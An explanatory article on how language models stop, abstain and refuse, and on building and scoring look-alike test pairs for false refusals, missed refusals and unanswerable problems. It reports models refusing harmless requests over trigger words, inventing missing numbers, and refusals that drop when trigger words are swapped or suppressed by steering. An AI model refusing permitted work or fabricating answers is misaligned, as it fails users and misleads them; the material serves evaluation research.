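# When language models stop, abstain and refuse on inputs that look alike

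## How a language model ends an answer, says it does not know, and refuses

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next, and software builds an answer by adding one piece at a time. Developers first train the program on an enormous amount of writing. They then train it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and, in many recent models, reason at length before answering.

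Besides answering questions, a language model's output should end at a sensible point (halting), state when a question has no answer or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it (abstention), and decline harmful requests (safety refusal). The model produces all three behaviors by predicting the next piece of text, so in each case the response can depend on how an input looks when it should depend on what the input means.

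### Four inputs

The first of four example inputs is the word problem "A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils and shares the pencils equally among 24 pupils. How many does each pupil get?" The second is a gapped version of the same problem, with the number 8 deleted to leave "12 boxes of pencils". It reads just as smoothly but has no numerical answer. The third, "How do I kill a program that has frozen on my computer?", is harmless but contains the alarming word "kill". The fourth is a request for instructions for making an illegal weapon, and its exact wording does not matter.

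| Input | What a good model does | How a model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pencil problem | Computes 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 ÷ 24 = 4, gives 4, stops | Gives a wrong number, abstains, or runs on after the answer |
| Gapped pencil problem | Points out that the box size is missing, stops | Invents a box size and gives a number |
| Frozen-program question | Explains how to close the program | Refuses because of "kill" (a false refusal) |
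| Weapon request | Declines | Complies (a missed refusal) |

Inventing the missing number is a failure. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a contest problem that gives a contestant's total score and asks how many of her answers were correct. When researchers removed the scoring rule, the model made up point values to produce a number. A good response to the pencil problem with the box size missing can still be useful. It might add that each pupil gets half as many pencils as a box holds, which is true for any box size.

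### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the mathematics. For a prompt $x$ and an output of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the model's probability for one token, given the prompt and all the output so far. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match its training text as closely as possible. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

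A language model outputs probabilities, and a decoding rule turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This takes little compute, but it can miss the most probable output overall. For example, one opening token might have probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, with a total probability of 0.18, and misses the second, with 0.36. It also never changes a token it has chosen, so the rest of an answer depends on its opening words.

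The alternative is to draw each token at random according to its probability. Here the user can set a temperature $T$, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThinkBrake* that the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference in their scores divided by the temperature $T$. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

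### Ending is one more prediction

A language model's vocabulary includes a stop token, and an output ends when the model produces it. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, the token that marks a finished reply is entry number 200002, and developers should stop running the model when it appears, according to OpenAI's guide. If the model never produces the stop token, the output continues until it reaches a length limit, sometimes repeating the same text.

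The probability of an output includes the probability of the stop token, multiplied in like that of any other token. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 after the complete pencil problem, then gives the stop token 0.8. The output "4" followed by a stop has probability 0.72. This procedure does not check the arithmetic. If the model invents a box size of 10 for the version that omits it and writes "5", the stop token can be just as likely, because the text so far looks like a finished answer.

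Developers usually train the stop token with the same objective as every other token. According to *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), this can make models stop too early or too late. Some translation models gave too much probability to short outputs and ended early. Some image-captioning models trained on long captions kept writing after they had covered everything relevant.

A test in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, is good evidence that models write such markers where training put them. The developers added the special tokens that open and close a chat message to the data for a stage before post-training. The resulting model wrote those tokens into its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The drop is poor evidence about mathematical ability,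 because most of it came from the scoring program, which could no longer read the answers.

### What the later training stages teach

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, and that training does little to make it behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, typically in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good example responses to prompts. Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse responses, either to train a separate reward model that scores outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to train the model directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks whose answers a program can check, and makes successful outputs more likely.

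Language models learn to stop at the end of a reply mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI's guide recommends ending supervised examples with the stop token, which teaches the model where a reply ends, rather than where a web page or a book ends.

Safety refusal also seems to come mostly from SFT, at least in Olmo 3. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples (4%) fall under safety, as do about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often answers gave harmful help at different stages of training, as judged by another model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model's unsafe rate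 was 39.0%. In the branch without reasoning training, it fell to 3.0% after SFT and was 3.9% at the end of training. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT, then rose to 9.8% by the end.

These rates cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. The frozen-program question is meant to detect such a model. Latif and colleagues mention earlier work in which extra safety examples made models safer but also made them refuse too many harmless requests. Their training method rewards a model for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones.

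Of the three behaviors, models are taught abstention least directly. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define it as a response that refrains from directly answering the question, for instance by expressing a lack of knowledge or by pointing out what cannot be answered. A partial answer can qualify. They illustrate why abstention matters with an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They distinguish abstention from refusal on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. This distinction matters because "I can't answer that" could begin either kind of response.

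The researchers also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its post-training. SFT and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, such as those with a false premise. But post-training made abstention worse on questions whose context lacks a needed detail, like the incomplete pencil problem. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply during SFT, and the researchers suspect that the SFT data contained few of them. RLVR then reduced abstention further. They hypothesize that this happened because RLVR rewards definite, checkable answers.

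Developers can deliberately train a model to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) starts with SFT on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so that the model does not learn to favour one response, and then applies reinforcement learning. In experiments on models that answer questions about images, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found that SFT raised refusals for lack of evidence above 80%, but for one model 30.8% of responses were mixed, combining a refusal with other content. A mixed response might say that the box size is missing and then give "5" anyway, which would be of little use to the school.

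### Reasoning models end twice

A reasoning-trained model writes a reasoning trace, often long, before its final answer. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or by SFT on traces from another reasoning model. The trace has its own end marker, so the model predicts two endings, one for the trace and one for the answer.

In the gpt-oss format, a model asked for 2 + 2 writes a short trace noting that this is simple arithmetic, then a marker that closes that message, then the answer in a separate message, and finally the stop token. In many other models, a single token closes the trace. Song and colleagues describe how, at the end of each sentence in the trace, the model chooses between that token and the most likely next word. If it chooses the word, the trace continues, whether or not the model has already found the answer. Continuing after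 finding the answer is known as overthinking.

In a good reasoning trace for the pencil problem, the model would identify the missing number and stop. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) likewise describes an ideal system as one that notices a necessary premise is missing and stops reasoning there.

The trace also matters for safety, because a model can write harmful material in its trace and then refuse in its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore score the trace and the final answer separately. OpenAI warns developers that it did not train the gpt-oss traces to the same safety standards as the final answers, and advises them not to show the traces to users.

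### Looking inside the model

A model's hidden states provide evidence beyond its output text. They are long lists of numbers that the model computes from the text so far, and a final step converts the last of them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Baptista and colleagues note that this representation is useful for tasks other than predicting the next token.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Researchers might collect the hidden states from a thousand answers, label each answer right or wrong, train a probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on answers it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information related to correctness, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

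The usual measure of a probe is AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe scores three right answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC measures only ranking, so anyone who wants a model to abstain below some score still has to choose the cut-off.

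Steering tests whether a direction in a model's hidden states that is associated with a behaviour also causes it. Researchers add or remove the direction while the model runs and watch whether the behaviour changes. They have done this with a refusal direction, along which a model's tendency to refuse rises or falls. Later training can undo the effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers suppressed refusals and then trained the models further. SFT brought back much of the refusing, even though the researchers estimated that only about 0.1% of the training examples were explicit refusals. RLHF, which pushes towards refusal through a much sparser signal, left the suppression in place.

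### Three questions

Three questions remain open for someone testing a model on inputs like these four. The first is whether the model has a reliable correctness signal, meaning something in its hidden states or output probabilities that predicts whether its answer is right. Such a signal might separate a correct "4" on the complete pencil problem from an invented "5" on the incomplete one. The second is whether surface cues, which are features of wording, grammar or format that do not settle the right response, can override the refusal behavior a model has learned, so that it declines the frozen-program question or complies with the weapon request. The third is whether reasoning training helps, or whether a longer trace mostly gives the model more opportunity to make up a box size.

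## Building and scoring a test of look-alike inputs

If a model abstains on 100 word problems that each lack a number, it may have noticed the gaps, or it may abstain on every word problem. A tester can find out which by also giving it the complete version of each problem. Two inputs like these, nearly identical in form but calling for different behaviour, are a look-alike pair. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a general method of collecting inputs within a small distance of an original input and labelling each with its own right answer. The paper argues that such a set tests whether a model has learned the task more accurately than randomly chosen items do.

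### Choosing what to hold fixed

The tester first picks a surface cue that both inputs in a pair will share, such as the word "kill" or the layout of a school maths problem.

Paired prompts that test refusals usually share word-level features, but they can share a topic instead. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts that name the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. A model that refuses whenever the topic comes up will fail on the harmless prompts.

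*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) keeps much more of the input fixed. In every version, someone uses exactly the same words to share a birdhouse they built, and only an earlier clause shows whether they want recognition or blunt criticism. This helps a tester who plans to train a probe, because the probe can use hidden states from a point where the surrounding words are identical.

### Making the partner

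To test abstention on missing information, the tester deletes one premise that the answer needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) does this carefully enough to serve as a template. It treats a problem as a set of variables, equations linking them, some known values and a target to solve for. The problem is underspecified if the equations and known values do not determine the target. In the pencil problem, each pupil's share is $12s/24$, where $s$ is the number of pencils in a box, so the share cannot be calculated without $s$. *QuestBench* separates underspecification from ambiguity, where the wording has several readings and each may have a good answer.

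The researchers built their school-maths set, GSM-Q, from the part of GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems, in which each problem has one irrelevant fact added. Annotators first solved the problems, and the researchers threw out any that an annotator found ambiguous or answered differently from the original. Annotators then translated each remaining problem into variables and equations, and a program checked that the equations gave the right answer. To make the gap, the researchers withheld one value that the answer needed, along with the irrelevant facts, and annotators removed the same material from the English text. This produced 23,642 tasks, and the researchers ran models on 288 of them.

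The models chose from a list of questions the one whose answer would make the problem solvable. On GSM-Q, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning-trained model, chose correctly 91.3% of the time, GPT-4o 86.8%, and Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B 41.0%. On logic puzzles with one missing fact, the best of these models scored about 50%. A list of possible questions is a strong hint that something may be missing, so the GSM-Q scores probably overstate how well the models would notice the gap unprompted.

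In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compare GSM-Q's underspecified problems with their answerable originals from GSM-Plus. The underspecified versions lack both needed information and an irrelevant fact that the originals contain, so each pair differs by two removals. Deleting the irrelevant fact from both versions would fix this when reusing GSM-Q for look-alike pairs.

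Another way to make a look-alike pair is to alter a problem that probably appears many times in models' training data. In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. This takes seven crossings. If the boat holds all three, it takes one. A model that still gives the seven-crossing solution has followed the familiar wording.

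To test refusals, the tester keeps a prompt's trigger words and changes its content from harmless to harmful. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance to a dangerous request. The types include words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), violent verbs with innocent targets (killing weeds), and violence inside a video game. The researchers then made the smallest edits that would turn these questions into clearly harmful requests, producing 200 harmful prompts. There are fewer because, for questions about discrimination and privacy, each harmful prompt is paired with two harmless ones. They varied the vocabulary and syntax within each type so that its score would not depend on one peculiar word.

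### Crossing meaning with surface

A pair that shares a trigger word shows whether a model can see past it. It does not show how much the word matters, because no item lacks it. If a model refuses the frozen-program question, the cause might be "kill", or it might refuse many questions about software. The tester therefore needs a version without the word, and a harmful request without it as well. That makes a two-by-two design, shown here with invented refusal rates:

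| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" 30% | "How do I close a program that has frozen?" 2% |
| Harmful | A harmful request containing an alarming word: 98% | The same request in mild words: 80% |

The differences across the rows show the effect of surface wording, which is 28 points for harmless requests and 18 for harmful ones. The differences down the columns show the effect of meaning, 68 and 78 points. This imaginary model responds mostly to meaning, but wording affects it enough to annoy users and let some harmful requests through. *Mood Matters* (2026) uses the same layout but varies grammatical form instead of vocabulary.

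*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how vocabulary affects refusals of harmful requests in five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. Replacing trigger words with substitutes lowered the refusal rate by 7.6 to 19.5 percentage points, with the smallest drop in the largest model, but the share of responses that a harm classifier flagged rose by at most 2.6 points. Most of the lost refusals therefore did not become answers that the classifier flagged. The substitutes may also have changed the request in some prompts, which is one reason to have people check the items.

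The same design works for abstention. The gapped pencil problem, which only looks complete, can be paired with a problem that seems to lack information but has an answer: "A school buys some boxes of 8 pencils and gives each pupil a quarter of a box. How many pencils does each pupil get?" The answer is 2, however many boxes the school buys. A model that abstains whenever it reads "some boxes" will get this wrong.

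### Checking the items with human readers

Each item needs to be checked by people who do not know its intended label. For a maths problem, they try to solve it and, if they cannot, say what is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked participants whether each question was answerable, then asked for the answer or an explanation of what was missing. These checks catch mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a whole set of web search queries from AbstentionBench after finding that many were answerable without the supposedly essential context.

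For refusals, raters should judge how harmful a request is separately from how harmful it looks. *Membrane* (2026) did this for 100 harmless counterparts to harmful requests, with three of the paper's authors independently rating each one. No request was considered harmful by more than one rater, and 97 were considered harmful by none. But the average rating for looking harmful was only 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. Although the harmless labels were sound, the paper acknowledges that the prompts were poor look-alikes, so refusal rates on them show how often models refuse ordinary harmless requests.

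### Checking that the form does not reveal the label

A test can also fail because its unanswerable items share a giveaway. For part of AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question of a maths problem. The pencil problem would become "How many does each pupil get?" That is unanswerable, but a model could learn to abstain on very short problems without looking for a missing premise. Deleting one number, as in QuestBench, gives a much weaker cue.

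Deleting even one word to make a problem unanswerable also shortens it. The tester can match the lengths by deleting an unneeded word from the answerable version, so that "12 boxes of 8 yellow pencils" loses "8" in the unanswerable version and "yellow" in the answerable one. Counting digits would still separate the two, so the set should also contain answerable problems with few numbers and unanswerable ones with many.

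To check whether form leaks the label, one can train a simple classifier on form alone, using features such as length, number of digits and opening word, and test it on held-out pairs. An AUC well above 0.5 means the form leaks the label. Both members of a pair must go on the same side of the train-test split. *They Infer What You Meant* guards against such leaks by writing each intent in eight phrasings and testing on a phrasing left out of training. *Safety for Whom?* compares refusal rates within four bands of prompt length.

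### What XSTest found in 2023

Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2, a small model from the French company Mistral, and GPT-4. They ran Llama 2 and the Mistral model with and without a system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the conversation. People labelled every response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers responses that refuse and then answer.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full compliance |
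|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt rarely refused anything, even in the harmful half of the test, so it looks like the best model by a wide margin when only the harmless half is scored. In the same table, a safety prompt reduced missed refusals but increased false ones.

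With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game. GPT-4's failures were concentrated in questions about fictional characters' private details, and it fully refused 52% of those questions. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was over-sensitivity to particular words. They also noted that failing a type of prompt in any such test shows a weakness, but passing it does not show a general strength, particularly when every prompt is one short English question.

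### False-refusal tests in 2025 and 2026

XSTest is still widely used. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combines it with OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that seem toxic, and OR-Bench-Hard, its most borderline subset. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OR-Bench with two paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. Other current sets include FalseReject, which covers 44 safety categories, and FORTRESS, which *BioTIER* (2026) describes as pairing adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and political violence with harmless counterparts.

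For recent commercial models, XSTest has become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the main public sets in August 2026. These are the lowest and highest shares of prompts labelled harmless to which a model wrote a refusal:

| Test set | Prompts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
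| CoCoNot | 149 | 0% | 1.3% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

The bottom of the table still shows differences between models, but the high refusal rates need careful interpretation. They may come from harder look-alikes or from prompts whose "harmless" label a careful reader would dispute, and the rates don't show which.

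Which models appear to refuse too much also depends on the test set. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models on newly generated borderline questions and compared the ranking with those from older tests. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.38 with OKTest and −0.16 with XSTest, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found several models that refused far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench, the reverse of the pattern in Jordan's results, though it used the full OR-Bench and different models. A tester should probably use at least two sets and report the results separately.

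Harmful prompts belong in the test even when its main purpose is to measure false refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, includes 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models tested refused at least 95% of them, but seven refused only between 9% and 73%. If one of those seven rarely refuses legitimate research questions, that is weak evidence of good judgement.

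### Turning responses into scores

Before scoring, the tester has to decide what counts as each behaviour, including whether a correct abstention must name the missing fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) asked models how many facts were missing from incomplete logic problems. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems but struggled to give the right number. They would pass a rule that only required them to notice a gap, but would often fail a stricter one.

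When scoring refusals, the tester should record what stopped each response. Jordan found that Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while the provider's separate classifier stopped another 17.4% before or during generation. Counting every unanswered prompt as a refusal by the model would attribute to it a rate that comes mostly from the classifier. An empty response caused by a token limit should count as a failed call.

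With labels in place, the main scores are:

$$\text{abstention recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{items that call for abstention}}$$

$$\text{abstention precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

$$\text{false-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals of harmless requests}}{\text{harmless requests}}$$

$$\text{missed-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{compliances with harmful requests}}{\text{harmful requests}}$$

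The pair score is the share of pairs in which the model gets both members right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* calls the same idea contrast consistency.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of problems, each with one gapped problem and one complete problem. One model correctly abstains on 40 gapped problems and wrongly abstains on 5 complete ones. It solves 85 of the other complete problems and gets 10 wrong. A second model abstains on all 200 problems, which is correct for every gapped problem and wrong for every complete one.

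| Score | First model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40/100 = 40% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Precision | 40/45 = 89% | 100/200 = 50% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pair score | between 25% and 40% | 0% |

F1, a common way to combine precision and recall into one number, is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it ranks the useless model higher. The pair score does not, because a model that treats both members of a pair alike can never get both right. The pair score also shows how often the successes fall in the same pairs, which the separate totals do not. A model that gets 40 gapped and 85 complete problems right out of 100 pairs could have anywhere from 25 to 40 pairs fully right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore compares a model's pair score with the range of scores possible at its accuracy.

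Precision depends on the mix of items. If the first model were tested on 900 complete problems and 100 gapped ones, and still abstained wrongly on 5% of the complete ones, it would make 45 wrong abstentions and its precision would fall from 89% to 47%. The wrong-abstention rate would stay at 5%, so it is worth reporting too. Small samples also make the scores uncertain. A recall of 40% measured on 100 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

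### Allowing for errors by the judge

Reading thousands of responses by hand takes a lot of work, so testers usually automate the labelling. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy but unreliable. Röttger and colleagues found that it counted GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal. In Jordan's data, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from judge models, and it undercounted refusals by Opus 5.

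A classifier that detects harmful text is unsuitable for counting false refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that refusing a harmless question produces safe text, so the classifier labels the refusal "safe" and the failure goes uncounted.

The remaining option is to use another language model as the judge. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' scores across models had a correlation of 0.990 for false-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful-compliance rates. One judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%, so a low harmful-compliance rate from a single judge is not very reliable.

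Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the distortion. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of abstention, $q_1$ the chance that the judge recognises an abstention, and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a non-abstention. The expected observed rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Kirichenko and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It caught 83% of abstentions, and its other published figures imply that it recognised about 91% of non-abstentions. With those values, a true abstention rate of 40% would be measured as about 39%. If the judge had been equally accurate on both, so that $q_1 = q_0 = 0.88$, the same true rate would be measured as $0.4 \times 0.88 + 0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.424$, or 42%, because missed abstentions and false alarms would nearly cancel.

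Judge errors that distort a measured rate by only one or two points can distort it much more when the behaviour is rare. On the complete problems in the worked example, the true wrong-abstention rate is 5%. With the symmetric judge, the measured rate would be $0.05 \times 0.88 + 0.95 \times 0.12$, or about 16%, and measured precision would be 73% instead of 89%. If the true false-refusal rate were 1% or 2%, most of the rate measured with such a judge would come from its mistakes.

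Solving the formula for $\theta$ corrects the estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This turns 0.424 back into 0.40. The tester has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from responses that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge is right on 90% of positives and 70% of negatives. Even with an unlimited test set, the tester then needs about 200 human-labelled responses to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

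The correction can also mislead when a tester uses one set of human labels for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can reverse a comparison if the judge is more accurate on one model's responses than on another's. Suppose model A truly abstains on 40% of gapped problems and model B on 45%, but B's abstentions are vaguer and the judge recognizes only 70% of them. Correcting both with the 88% figures gives 40% for A and 34% for B. Having people label a sample from each model avoids the problem.

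The judge's prompt should leave out the intended label. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt includes the item's correct abstention label, with a warning that it may be noisy, which could bias the judge towards marking the model right. Jordan's two judges received only the request and the response. One human reader also labelled 100 deliberately difficult responses, and where the judges agreed with each other, their label matched the human's 91% of the time. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the response a refusal or partial refusal and the human labelled it compliance, so these judges would tend to overstate false refusals.

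### Asking more than once

Because models usually sample their output, one response per item can miss a failure that users will meet. If a model fails on a prompt with probability 10% each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The same arithmetic gives much lower success rates for pairs. If each member succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed on a given try 81% of the time and on all ten tries only 12% of the time.

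But a 10% failure rate across a whole test can also mean that the model always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. Ten tries would then still find failures on only 10% of prompts. Jordan's data suggest that refusals are closer to this second case. When the six models got four more tries at each harmless or controversial prompt they had refused, 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers, depending on the model. These shares are rough, because they rise to between 22% and 35% under a looser rule for responses on which the judges disagreed.

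To distinguish the two cases, the tester can run every item ten times at the temperature users will get, then report both the average failure rate per try and the share of items that failed at least once. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, so occasional failures are unlikely to show up. Even then, the output may not be fully repeatable. Röttger and colleagues still got slightly different responses from GPT-4 to the same prompts.

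## Measuring whether a model carries a signal of its own correctness

A test of look-alike pairs shows how often a model invents an answer, but not whether the model has a correctness signal that could have flagged the mistake. If it does, developers may be able to use that signal to make the model abstain. Otherwise they have to train the model to do something new.

A tester can look for a correctness signal in three ways. The easiest is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, which works with any model. The tester can also read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, but many deployed models do not reveal them. Training a probe requires the most access, because the tester needs the model's hidden states. It also requires a set of answers already labelled right or wrong.

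Each method gives every answer a score, and a score that ranks answers well can still be a bad estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and rates the right ones at 0.99 and the wrong ones at 0.95. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but the scores are poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the answers are right. Testers measure calibration error by grouping answers with similar scores, finding the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. If all the answers here fall in one group, the average score is 0.97 and half the answers are right, so the calibration error is 0.47. A cut-off of 0.97 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, while a cut-off of 0.5 would accept them all.

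### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed Anthropic's models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples mainly improved its calibration, with less effect on how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

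When the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and even the largest model chose that option too rarely, which is a warning for anyone testing abstention. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Models trained to do this on trivia had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on the school maths problems in GSM8K.

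Testers now often ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Stated confidence can also be far too high on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems. Picking problems this way makes overconfidence more likely, because it favors problems where the model overestimates its chances. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since they tended to be higher for the problems the model resolved.

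On easier questions, self-reported confidence can rank correct answers above wrong ones very well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two model families on 100 trivia questions, though the models made only nine and eight errors. When a different but equivalent prompt asked for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

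Stated confidence also may not estimate correctness at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUC on average.

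In models without reasoning traces, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. This is evidence against the simple explanation that confidence tracks correctness and the model abstains when confidence falls below some level. High stated confidence in an invented "5" would therefore be decent evidence that the model will stand by the answer, and weaker evidence that the answer is right.

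### Reading the output probabilities

For a yes/no question, the margin is the difference between the raw scores that the model gives to the two answers:

$$m = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

If the model has to choose between yes and no and takes the more likely one, it answers yes whenever $m$ is above zero. At a temperature of 1, the probability of yes is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 2 gives an 88% probability of yes.

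The margin requires no training data or second question. It can show that a model leans towards yes more strongly in true cases than in false ones, even when every written answer is the same, but it misses any information that doesn't reach the output scores.

Longer answers are harder to score this way, because a sentence's probability depends on its length and how common its words are. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that one model gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates".

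Reasoning traces also make a model's signal of its own correctness harder to measure. In the four models without traces that Kumaran tested, output probabilities separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better than output probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the trace, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

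### Training a probe

Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, recorded a model's hidden states as it read each one, and trained a probe on five topics to classify the sixth. The probe was right 71% of the time on one 7-billion-parameter model and 83% on another. When asked directly, the first model was right no more than 52% of the time, or 56% with labelled examples in the prompt, and it tended to answer "true".

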